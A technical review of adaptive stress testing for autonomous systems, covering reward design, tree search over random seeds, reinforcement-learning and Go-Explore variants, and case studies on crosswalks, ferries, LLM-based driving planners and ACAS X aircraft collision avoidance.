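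Anyone who implements the reward from the published formulas should check the sign of the likelihood term. Koren and colleagues subtract a term and recommend making it proportional to the log-likelihood, and Corso and colleagues list the log-likelihood as a cost. Taken literally, both would make the agent prefer improbable disturbances, although the surrounding text makes clear that it is meant to prefer likely ones.

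The pedestrian example also replaces the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its average. This distance is zero for the most likely disturbance whatever the units, which avoids the problem of comparing densities over runs of different lengths. But for a normal distribution the log-likelihood falls with the square of the distance, so the tester needs to square it. Summing the unsquared distances would give five drops of 3 m the same 15-point penalty as one drop of 15 m, although the density of the first path is about 10³⁹ times as high.

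### Random seeds in place of disturbances

An agent in an MDP has to see the state, and many simulators don't show it. Lee and colleagues received the collision avoidance software as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden between calls. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their simulator joins separate models of a ship's machinery, rudder and other parts, and some models may expose only their inputs and outputs. The agent steers other ships to try to cause a collision with a vessel that carries avoidance software.

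When the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is a *partially observable* MDP. Hidden states that require different disturbances can then produce the same observation. Sitorus and colleagues found two remedies in earlier work on AST. One, which they use in their own system, is a neural network with a memory of past observations. The other, from Lee and colleagues, is a search tree that identifies each hidden state by the random seeds that led to it.

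A computer generates "random" numbers with a deterministic calculation that starts from a number called the *seed*, so the same seed always produces the same numbers. In this version of AST, the agent picks a seed at each step, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator then returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

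The search can return to an earlier situation without saving or restoring the simulator's hidden state. To get back to where an earlier run was after three steps, it resets the simulator and replays the same three seeds. Since the simulator has no other source of randomness, it reaches exactly the same state, including the hidden parts.

The drawback of using seeds is that the agent cannot choose a particular disturbance. Seeds 7 and 8 produce unrelated gusts, so an agent that has found a downdraft that lowers the aircraft by 2.8 m cannot make it slightly stronger. It has to draw more seeds, and only about one in 740 lowers the aircraft by 3 m or more.

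Even so, choosing seeds step by step can save a lot of work. A search could try 500 seeds for the first gust, keep the one with the strongest downdraft, and do the same for each of the other four gusts. After 2,500 seeds, the five gusts it has kept add up to a drop of about 15.2 m on average, so the aircraft fails slightly more than half the time. Monte Carlo simulation needs a hundred billion runs for one failure because all the strong gusts have to occur in the same run.

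This imaginary search is easier than a real one because it starts with the information that a downdraft is bad at every step. With real software, a disturbance that looks harmless may lead to a failure 20 steps later. The agent therefore has to use the outcomes of its runs to learn which early disturbances are promising.

### One iteration of the tree search

Monte Carlo tree search does this by building a tree of the choices it has tried. In the version for hidden states, each node of the tree stands for a sequence of seeds. The start of the run is the root, and every seed tried there leads to a node of its own. Each iteration simulates one complete run:

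1. Reset the simulator to its starting state and begin at the root.
2. At a node that is already in the tree, either draw a new seed at random or reuse one tried there before, according to the rules below. Advance the simulator by one step with that seed and move to the node it leads to.
3. Repeat step 2 until the sequence of seeds is one that the tree does not yet contain, and add it as a new node.
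4. Complete the run from there with random seeds.
5. Go back through the seeds chosen inside the tree. For each one, update the average of the rewards collected from that step to the end of the run.
6. If the return of the whole run is the highest so far, save its complete sequence of seeds.

Each random seed produces a disturbance drawn from the disturbance model, so the random completion in step 4 is an ordinary Monte Carlo run that starts from an unusual state. Lee and colleagues expect the best path to come from one of these completions, but the tree doesn't record them individually, so step 6 is necessary. After the search, an engineer can use the saved seeds to replay the failure exactly.

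To reuse a seed in step 2, the search picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the seed's average reward so far, N the number of visits to the node, n the number of times the search has tried this seed there, and c a constant. This rule is the *upper confidence bound*. The first term favors seeds that have done well. The second favors seeds with few trials, whose averages are still unreliable, and it shrinks as the trials accumulate.

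Lee and colleagues set c to 100 in their aircraft experiments. At a node with 100 visits, a seed tried once then gets 215 extra points and a seed tried 25 times gets 43. The bonus for failure has to be large enough to make failure worthwhile, but its size also changes how widely the search explores. With a bonus of 11, the second term overwhelms any difference in the averages, and the search spreads its trials almost evenly. With a bonus of 100,000, one failure in 25 trials raises a seed's average by 4,000 points. As long as that average holds, the search will practically never go back to a seed whose single trial was safe, since c √(ln N) reaches 4,000 only after e¹⁶⁰⁰ visits.

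The upper confidence bound also causes a problem when there are too many possible actions to try them all. A seed with no trials has n = 0, which makes its value infinite, so the search always picks an untried seed. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) points out that the search would then never try the same action twice in a continuous space. The tree would be one step deep, with a single trial for each seed.

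*Progressive widening* prevents this by limiting the number of seeds at a node to about kN^α, where N is again the number of visits and k and α are constants. Only when the number of seeds is below the limit does the search draw a new one. With the settings of Lee and colleagues, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the limit grows as follows:

| Visits to the node | Limit on seeds | Average visits per seed |
|---|---|---|
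| 10 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 320 | 6 |

They ran 2,000 iterations for each encounter between two aircraft, so the last row describes the root at the end of a search. With these settings, the search tries many different first disturbances rather than exploring any of them closely. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026), which uses the same algorithm to plan reliability tests, sets k = 3 and α = 0.5. These values allow only about 134 seeds after 2,000 visits, with 15 visits each.

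The limit of 320 seeds is somewhat restrictive for the aircraft in random gusts, because the strongest downdraft among 320 random gusts is usually a little under 3 m, and deeper nodes in the tree get fewer visits and so fewer seeds. A search with these settings might well need more than 2,000 iterations to find the failure, though far fewer than Monte Carlo simulation would need.

The search also saves only the run with the highest return, so it can find a failure and not keep it. Suppose the bonus is 50 and the search finds the 15 m downdraft in otherwise still air. This run scores −67.1, so a harmless drift that scores −17.1 replaces it as the best run. A tester can avoid this by saving every failing run separately.

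### What the simulator must provide

Lee and colleagues and Koren and colleagues both connect the search to the simulator through only three functions. One resets the simulator to a given starting state. Another advances it by one step and returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance if there is one. The third checks whether the run is over. Each iteration is one run, so the maximum number of simulator steps is easy to predict. A search with 2,000 iterations of at most 50 steps takes up to 100,000 simulator steps.

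Searching over seeds requires less of the simulator than some other methods do. Many path-planning algorithms, for instance, must be able to start the simulator in any state they choose, or at least measure how close two states are, but a search over seeds doesn't need to do either.

Replaying seeds to return to a state works only if every random number in the simulator comes from the seed. If one component takes its randomness from the system clock, the same seeds lead to a different state each time, and the averages in the search tree mix unrelated situations. The simulator must also be able to calculate the likelihood of the disturbances it draws. This is simple for a normally distributed gust but harder if the disturbances come from a complicated program that can generate them without giving their probability density.

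### No guarantee after a finite number of runs

Lee and colleagues cite a proof that tree search with progressive widening approaches the optimal solution as the number of iterations goes to infinity, but the proof doesn't establish how good the solution is after 2,000 iterations.

In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) showed that the original convergence proof for tree search with the upper confidence bound was incomplete, because it assumed that the total reward at each node settles exponentially fast around its expected value. The rewards at a node come from a search further down the tree whose choices are still changing, and exponential settling is unlikely even in much simpler problems. They proved convergence for a modified rule, in which the exploration term grows like N^(1/4)/n^(1/2) instead of √(ln N / n). With a fixed set of actions, the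 error from limited simulation then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs.

This rate omits a constant that can be extremely large. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) studied a chain of D decisions, each to stop or continue. Stopping immediately gives a reward of 1 − 1/D. Each further step reduces the reward for stopping by 1/D, but continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. The search therefore has to continue through falling rewards to reach the highest one.

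Orseau and Munos derive a minimum number of runs before the search first reaches the end of a chain of decisions, using an exploration term of the same form as the one Shah and colleagues used. For a chain of 50 decisions, the number of steps in the longest aircraft runs, their formula gives a minimum with about ten million digits. Trying every branch of the tree would take only 2⁵⁰ runs, or about 10¹⁵. Their bound is even higher with the logarithmic term that AST uses.

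The chain is a worst case designed to mislead the search. Orseau and Munos note that, because the chain contains no randomness, an algorithm could escape it by never repeating a finished run. But a poorly scaled AST reward can mislead the search in a similar way. When the aircraft's miss distance is in meters, each 3 m downdraft makes the return worse until the fifth one brings the bonus.

*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) lists several guarantees for limited numbers of runs when the agent sees the full state. It describes the partially observable case as largely open and aims to fill part of that gap. Any such guarantee depends on how the rewards vary across the tree, which a tester doesn't know for a black box.

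If the search ends without a failure, either none is reachable from that starting state or the search missed it, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell which. If it finds a failure, a more likely one may still exist, since AST can get stuck at a local maximum, as Koren and colleagues warn. They also write that the most likely failure gives an upper bound on the likelihood of all others, but this holds only for the global maximum. The path a search returns shows only that the most likely failure is at least as likely as that path.

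### Falsification ignores likelihood

Falsification, the search for any failure at all, usually doesn't use a disturbance model. The tester writes the safety requirement as a logical formula and calculates a *robustness* score for each run. The score is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its magnitude shows by how wide a margin. An optimizer then searches for inputs that minimize the score.

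*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. Each input is ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, which the simulator turns into continuous signals. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterward, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, for a robustness of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, and the search ends because the robustness is negative, at −0.2.

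The score doesn't account for how often a driver would hold the throttle down for that long. This is reasonable for this requirement because the limit should hold whatever the driver does, so a probability distribution over drivers would add an unnecessary assumption. The inputs only have to stay within their permitted range.

With random disturbances, ignoring likelihood leads the search to a very different failure. Suppose a gust can move the aircraft by at most 20 m per step. Robustness is then lowest when every gust pushes the aircraft down by the full 20 m, for a total drop of 100 m. This path has about 3 × 10⁻⁴²⁵ times the density of the most likely failure path. A falsifier that stops at the first violation may return a less extreme path, but only by chance. AST gives every failure the same bonus, however severe, so the search gains nothing by making a failure worse.

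Some falsification methods try extreme inputs first. Corso and colleagues describe a tree search based on the idea that extreme disturbances are more likely to cause a violation. General knowledge about the system can also be enough to find one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose the inputs. On six of 21 benchmark requirements, it typically found a violation in the first simulation, and on 14 it needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools. Such knowledge, for example that full throttle makes a car go fast, helps a great deal in finding a failure but does little to identify which of many possible failures is the most probable.

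AST differs from falsification in its objective, not in its search algorithm. *Evaluating Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Property Falsification on Hybrid Systems* also treats the problem as an MDP, but it uses negative robustness as the reward and a short list of permitted inputs. Replacing that reward with AST's three-part reward would turn the falsifier into a form of AST, provided that the tester can supply a disturbance model.

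Corso and colleagues give two ways to add likelihood to a falsifier's cost. One is to subtract λ times the path's likelihood, where λ is a constant the tester chooses. This works poorly for very rare failures because the likelihoods differ too much in size. If the cost is the aircraft's miss distance and λ is above about 1,500, a run in still air has a lower cost than the most likely failure. If λ is below that, the likelihood changes a failure's cost by less than a hundred-millionth of a meter, so it has almost no influence on which failure the search selects. AST uses the logarithm of the likelihood, which is on a scale comparable to the cost.

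The other way is to rank every failing run above every safe run, then rank failing runs by likelihood alone and safe runs by miss distance alone. This removes the need to choose a bonus, and the harmless drift can no longer outrank a failure. But likelihood then affects the ranking only after a run has failed, so a search that builds its path step by step gets no early indication that a disturbance is improbable.

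## Searching slow simulators and searching without a distance to failure

Tree search over random seeds works with almost any simulator, but it cannot fine-tune a disturbance, and each search covers only one starting state. It also needs a miss distance to distinguish between safe runs, and a simulator fast enough for hundreds of thousands of steps. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers developed methods to get around these limitations and tested most of these methods on the same small problem.

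### The crosswalk problem

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for following the car ahead. In the test, a car drives at 25 miles per hour, or about 11 m per second, toward a crosswalk on a two-lane street while a pedestrian crosses, and a failure is a collision. The model was adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road like a vehicle in front, and it ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the curb.

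At each step, the agent chooses six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The disturbance model is a normal distribution centered on zero, so in the most likely run, each pedestrian walks straight ahead at a steady speed and the car measures without error. A run can last up to 100 steps, which makes up to 600 numbers for each pedestrian.

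The driving rule is deliberately simple and not very safe, so the experiments are mainly useful for comparing search methods.

### Training a network to choose disturbances

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the search tree with a neural network. The network receives the current situation and outputs the center of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws the next disturbance. Training repeats four steps:

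1. Simulate a batch of runs with the current network.
2. For each disturbance, estimate how much better or worse the run went than the network usually does from that state. This difference is the *advantage*.
3. Adjust the network to make disturbances with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
4. Limit the size of the adjustment, because the estimates are noisy and a large change can wipe out earlier progress.

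Unlike a search over seeds, a network can make a gust slightly stronger by shifting its output.

Koren and colleagues compared the two methods on three versions of the crosswalk problem. A score closer to zero means the disturbances were closer to their most likely values.

| Version | Tree search, simulator steps | Network, simulator steps | Tree search, score | Network, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
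| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane center | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

They write that the network needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but in the second, easy version it needed 43%. The tree search figures are also the average for a single search multiplied by 100, to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. A single search took about 4.9 million steps in the first version, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. Compared with a single search, the network used one-sixth as many steps in the first version and one-sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second.

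Tree search also scores lower because it draws its measurement errors at random and cannot switch them off. When Koren and colleagues rescored its paths as if these errors were zero, the scores improved to −71, −15 and −104, cutting the network's lead by more than half in every version.

A better score does not always mean a more likely path, either. The penalty at each step is ln(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which grows even more slowly than the unsquared distance discussed earlier. For the drifting aircraft, five drops of 3 m would cost 6.9 points and one drop of 15 m only 2.8, so the far less likely path would get the better score.

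### One training run for many starting positions

That network needed the simulator's state as input and had to be trained separately for each starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both restrictions with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Its only inputs are its previous disturbance and the starting conditions. These are enough in principle, because the starting conditions and the disturbances so far determine the state.

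Five starting conditions varied: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's position and speed. Each training run began with random values within the range of each condition. Training a separate network for each point on a grid would take 32 networks with two values per condition and 243 with three.

For the comparison, they cut each range in half, which gave 32 boxes.

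| Method | Boxes with a collision | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search at the center of each box | 21 | −146 |
| Earlier network, trained separately at each center | 29 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, trained separately at each center | 30 | −126 |
| One recurrent network for the whole range, tested at the centers | 25 | −99 |
| The same network, tested at sampled points in each box | 32 | −92 |

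The shared network found the most likely collision by this score, and it wasn't at any of the 32 centers. But the network missed seven centers, more than the separately trained networks did, and its perfect result came from taking the best of the points sampled in each box. It is therefore good for finding vulnerable starting positions, but a tester checking whether a particular position can lead to a collision should train on that position as well. The score also leaves out how often each starting position occurs.

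### When the reward leads away from failure

A tester may have no good way to measure how close a run came to failure. Every safe run then gets the same final penalty, so the rewards of safe runs differ only because some runs are more likely than others. The safe run with the highest reward has the most likely disturbance at every step, and a well-built system survives those disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that the reward may then lead the agent away from failures.

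In the drifting aircraft example, a network that starts with gusts as variable as the real ones has about a 10⁻¹¹ chance of producing a failure in each run. Without a miss distance, training rewards the network for calmer air. Once it has halved the spread of its gusts, the chance of a failure is below 10⁻⁴⁰. A larger bonus for failure makes no difference, because the network has never received it.

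Reinforcement learning researchers call this a hard-exploration problem. Their classic example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to complete several tasks without reward before reaching the next level. Go-Explore, an algorithm that set records on that game, stores the situations it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. Koren and Kochenderfer's version for a black-box simulator works like this:

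1. Keep a pool of *cells*. A cell stands for a step number and a rounded disturbance, and it stores the sequence of disturbances that led there.
2. Pick a cell at random, favoring those with a high estimated return and those the search has rarely used.
3. Reset the simulator and replay the stored sequence.
4. Continue with random disturbances, drawn evenly from the permitted range.
5. Add any new cells to the pool. If the run reached a known cell with a better score or in fewer steps, replace the stored sequence.

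Drawing disturbances evenly in step 4 already helps a lot, because strong disturbances become as common as weak ones. If each gust can move the aircraft by up to 5 m either way and all values are equally likely, one run in 120 ends in failure. But this advantage disappears in long runs. If the aircraft had to lose an average of 3 m per step for 50 steps, fewer than one run in 10¹⁴ would fail. A search that returns to a promising state doesn't have to find all 50 disturbances in a single run.

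The cells are crude, though. A 3 m drop at the third step falls into the same cell whether the aircraft had already lost or gained 6 m, and the pool keeps only one of the two histories. The original algorithm defines its cells by the state of the game, and a tester who can read the aircraft's altitude could similarly define cells by altitude.

Koren and Kochenderfer gave tree search, a recurrent network and Go-Explore the same budget of 100 iterations on three crosswalk problems:

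- In the easy one, ordinary walking led to a collision and the reward included a miss distance. All three methods found collisions. The network found the most likely one and Go-Explore the least likely.
- In the medium one, the pedestrian started farther away and there was no miss distance. The network found nothing, and tree search found a more likely collision than Go-Explore.
- The hard one was the same except that it had 100 steps of 0.05 seconds instead of 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Only Go-Explore found a collision.

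The other methods might have succeeded with a larger budget, but the order of the results suggests using Go-Explore for long runs without a miss distance, and a network when a miss distance is available.

### Working backward from a failure

Go-Explore finds failures by making large random disturbances, so the first ones it finds are rarely the most likely. To improve them, Koren and Kochenderfer used the *backward algorithm*, which trains a network on an existing failure. Training starts near the end of the failing path, where little is left to learn, and then moves the starting point back in stages to the beginning.

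Suppose a search has found a path on which the aircraft loses 3 m five times. The backward algorithm first starts its runs after the fourth drop, when one more 3 m drop is enough to cause a failure. An ordinary gust causes such a drop about once in 740 tries, so the network soon learns to produce it. The algorithm then starts its runs after the third drop, and the network has to learn only one new step. Because the network's actions still vary randomly, it can also find a more likely path than the one it started from.

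On the crosswalk problems, this improved every failure that the three search methods had found. On the easy problem, it brought the results of tree search and the network close to the best possible score. But it used batches ten times as large as those in the original searches, so some of the improvement may come from the extra simulation.

The same algorithm can carry a failure from a fast simulator to a slow one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched a simplified crosswalk simulator and then used each failure as the starting path in a more detailed one. They began ten steps before the end of that path and moved back four steps whenever a batch contained a failure. If the algorithm moved back five times in a row without finding one, they rejected the original failure and attributed it to the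 simplified simulator's inaccuracy. Such false failures often show up early, while the runs are still short.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | Expensive steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
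| Simple noise instead of a simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The backward algorithm used between 5% and 44% as many slow steps as a direct search. Whether it saves time overall depends on how long the fast steps take. In the third row, it saves time only if a fast step takes less than about a quarter as long as a slow one, while in the fourth it saves time even if both take equally long. The table has only one figure for each method, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

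Koren and colleagues also tried the method on DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator made by NVIDIA, with the car still using the simple driving rule. After 265,450 steps in a faster simulator, the algorithm found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours. At about nine seconds per step, a direct search of 44,800 steps would have taken more than four days, but they did not run one for comparison.

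Starting from the network already trained in the fast simulator reduced the number of steps in the slow simulator even further, to under 3,000 in the second and third rows. But in other trials, this network found no failure where a new one did, probably because it already favored a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored enough. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the trained network first and starting again with a new one if it finds no failure.

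The slow simulator may also contain failures that have no counterpart in the fast one, and starting from the fast simulator's failures makes the search less likely to find them. The researchers accept this because they want a likely and instructive failure, but they warn that it could lead to a serious underestimate of the total failure probability.

### Guidance that leaves the best path unchanged

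A miss distance guides the search but also changes the scores of safe runs, so a harmless drift could outscore the aircraft's failure in the earlier example. *Reward shaping*, adding rewards to guide learning, can avoid this if the additions cancel out.

The tester chooses a function Φ(s), called a potential, that is higher for states that seem closer to failure. At each step, the agent receives the increase in Φ as an extra reward. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the two ends:

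[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_last)] = Φ(s_end) − Φ(s₁)

If the tester sets Φ to zero at the end of every run, the total is −Φ(s₁) for every path that starts at s₁, so the ranking of those paths doesn't change. The standard reference is *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), which *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* cites.

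The cancellation also limits how much this kind of shaping can help. The tree search described earlier scores a disturbance by summing all the rewards from that step to the end of the run. Shaping changes this sum by the same amount for every disturbance available at that step, so it doesn't help the search. Shaping can help algorithms that score a disturbance using the rewards from a few steps and an estimate of the rest.

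In Koren and colleagues' formulation of AST, the general reward can include an extra term at every step. That term can change which path scores highest unless it cancels.

### Failures the car could have avoided

Sometimes a tester does want to change the answer. Koren notes in his 2021 thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, that it is almost always possible to force a failure in large, continuous problems. In two of the three original versions of the crosswalk problem, the pedestrian was to blame for the collisions. Only the version with the pedestrian 4 m away exposed a flaw in the car, which did not look for people approaching the curb.

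Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, therefore narrowed the failure set to collisions for which the car was at fault. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines a minimum safe distance and the required response when the distance is too short. With their settings, a car at 11 m per second needs about 9 m to stop for a stationary pedestrian. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. For all other runs, the final penalty depended on this fraction instead of the distance to the pedestrian.

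The car had done nothing wrong in most of the collisions found with the ordinary reward, but it broke the rules in every collision found with the new one, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. The search still favors likely disturbances, but the quality of its results depends on how well the rules assign blame.

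They also tried adding a bonus for failures unlike earlier ones, measuring the difference by the average distance between the paths. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the search with the ordinary reward returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to the car without the car being at fault. With the bonus, the search returned 15 failures of this kind, four in which the first car braked too little for a pedestrian, and six in which the second car got too close to the first. Because the bonus changes the score, the path with the highest score may no longer be the most likely failure.

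### Danger as people judge it

Some disturbances have no obvious probability. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a trained driving network on a simulated three-lane highway, where the agent controlled the eight nearest vehicles. Each vehicle could change lanes left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on, which makes 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations per step. The probability of one driver's move depends on what the others do, and nobody had a model of that dependence.

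They asked people to mark simulated situations as dangerous or safe and trained a classifier on the answers. At each step, the agent's reward was

(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h

where μ is the classifier's average estimate that the situation is dangerous, σ² is the variance of that estimate, β is a weight, and h is the distance to the vehicle ahead. When the classifier is unsure, the reward relies more on h.

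To check the results, they applied Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to the failures and also had people label each step as safe or unsafe. In one of two test situations, the median share of steps that were unsafe under the safety rules rose from 21% with h alone to 32% with the classifier. The human labels also showed more dangerous steps with the classifier, whose reward favors such steps. But this reward doesn't include likelihood, so the search doesn't look for the most likely failure. The search also receives the reward at every step and gets none for the crash itself, so a long dangerous run can score higher than a quick collision.

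### Ferries and ships

The problem of blame also arose in tests of ferries. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested an earlier version of the navigation software for milliAmpere 2, a small passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The software keeps the ferry on a fixed route and avoids other vessels only by changing speed. The agent steered the other vessels and added noise to the ferry's tracking. At first, most failures were vessels ramming a stationary ferry, so Vatle and colleagues counted only collisions in which the ferry was moving.

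They ran 50,000 simulations with an agent that could see the state and chose disturbances directly, and another 50,000 with one that chose only random seeds. The first produced 4,493 failures (9.0%) and the second 4,035 (8.1%), which suggests that hiding the simulator's state makes the search only slightly less effective here. They did not report how many failures purely random runs would produce, so we can't tell how much the search itself contributed. Not every failure involved contact, because a collision meant entering a safety zone that extended at least 22.5 m from the other vessel's position.

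One failure exposed a delay in the software, which updates its data on other vessels only every four seconds. The ferry was trying to pass behind a second vessel when that vessel changed course abruptly, and they collided 3.6 seconds after the last update. Vatle and colleagues concede that such "irrational behavior" by the other vessels makes the realism of some failures debatable.

Sitorus and colleagues limit this behavior by giving their agent less control. The agent gives each of the other ships a new waypoint whenever that ship reaches its previous one, rather than steering it continuously. Every waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination, and an extra reward term discourages sudden changes of course.

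An earlier version with one opposing ship had found only near-collisions, so the new agent controls two. The avoidance software they tested responds to one ship at a time, the one with the highest risk score, by halving the throttle and turning to starboard by a fixed angle. They report that the trained agent worked across different encounters and against another version of the avoidance software. Since they knew the main weakness beforehand, the experiment mostly tests whether the search can exploit a known flaw.

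### Planners built on language models

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied AST to language models that choose a simulated car's next maneuver on a highway. They froze the traffic at one moment and used a tree search to change the model's prompt. The search could set the requested driving style to cautious or aggressive, remove any of four kinds of sensor data, remove the worked examples, add sensor noise, or shuffle the order of the details. With at least one kind of sensor data left in, these options give 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 settings.

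For each setting, they sampled several decisions and measured how much the decisions differed. If C_a of N decisions choose maneuver a, the measure of disagreement is proportional to the product of (1 − C_a/N) over the five possible maneuvers. It is zero when all the decisions are the same and highest when they are evenly spread across the maneuvers. With five decisions, a split of three to two scores about 73% of the maximum.

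A model that confidently chooses a maneuver that causes a crash would score zero on this measure, so Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a reward based on how badly the chosen maneuvers turned out. This requires a way to score each maneuver's outcome. With either measure, the agent's reward for changing the prompt is the resulting increase in the measure. These increases add up to the value for the final prompt because the intermediate values cancel, as in reward shaping.

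Testing all 240 settings with five decisions each takes 1,200 model calls for one moment of traffic. Testing 20 moments takes 24,000 calls, which the paper estimates could cost more than $100, so tree search is mainly a way to save money here. The paper's first driving tests used small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the prompts were changed by hand, DeepSeek-R1 14B gave inconsistent answers less often than Llama 3.2 3B.

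The search has no disturbance model, so it treats a prompt missing three kinds of sensor data as just as likely as one with a little noise. It can show which changes disrupt a planner, but to find the most likely failure, a tester would also need to know how often the sensors fail and in what combinations.

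## Failures found in aircraft collision avoidance, and how they are sorted

Lee and colleagues developed the tree search over random seeds to test the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. Both systems are a last resort when air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. Lee and colleagues were part of the team that validated ACAS X, and they reported their findings to its developers.

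### Advisories, pilots and encounters

Both systems track nearby aircraft and issue a *resolution advisory* when they detect a conflict, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The advisory is an instruction to the pilot about vertical speed, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or not to descend. If the danger continues, the system can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction. The aircraft also exchange messages so that the systems don't direct both to climb or both to descend.

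TCAS chooses its advisories using hard-coded rules. ACAS X looks them up in a numerical table that engineers optimized with a probabilistic model of the airspace, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in 2018, but in June 2026 AIN reported that no airline was using it yet. One manufacturer expected it to enter service between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress intervened.

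The simulated pilots always obey advisories, but they take five seconds to respond to an initial advisory and three seconds to respond to a later change. During the first delay they fly as they had intended, and during any later delay they keep following the previous advisory.

These delays use up much of the available time. Suppose ACAS X tells an aircraft in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates upward at a quarter of g, the expected response, for about three seconds. Ten seconds after the advisory, the aircraft has climbed only about 86 feet, less than the 100 feet of vertical separation that would rule out a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

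For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions, speeds and headings from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace. They chose realistic starts that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The same model supplied the disturbances, which were the pilots' maneuvers. An active advisory overrides the pilot's choice of climb rate but not of speed or turn rate. For encounters between three aircraft, they spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle, all heading for the center and due to arrive after about 40 seconds. The simulated sensors had no noise, so every failure had to come from interactions between the pilots' maneuvers and the software's advice.

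### What the search found

The search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 two-aircraft starts and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of the starts. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per start, it found an NMAC from 25 of 100 starts. Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with Monte Carlo simulation on 100 two-aircraft starts, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more NMACs as the time increased, while Monte Carlo simulation found none.

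The 18% and 25% are success rates for the search, not collision risks, because an adversary chose the pilots' maneuvers. They also don't show that three aircraft are more dangerous than two, since the starting conditions and the number of simulations differed.

In one of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft are turning toward each other, which shortens the time until they meet. Aircraft 1 also changes its climb rate twice before ACAS X tells it to climb. During the five seconds before its pilot responds, the two aircraft cross in altitude, so aircraft 1 starts its climb from below aircraft 2. The advice was sensible when ACAS X gave it, but following it now brings the aircraft closer together. ACAS X reverses the advisory, the pilot needs another three seconds to respond, and the NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

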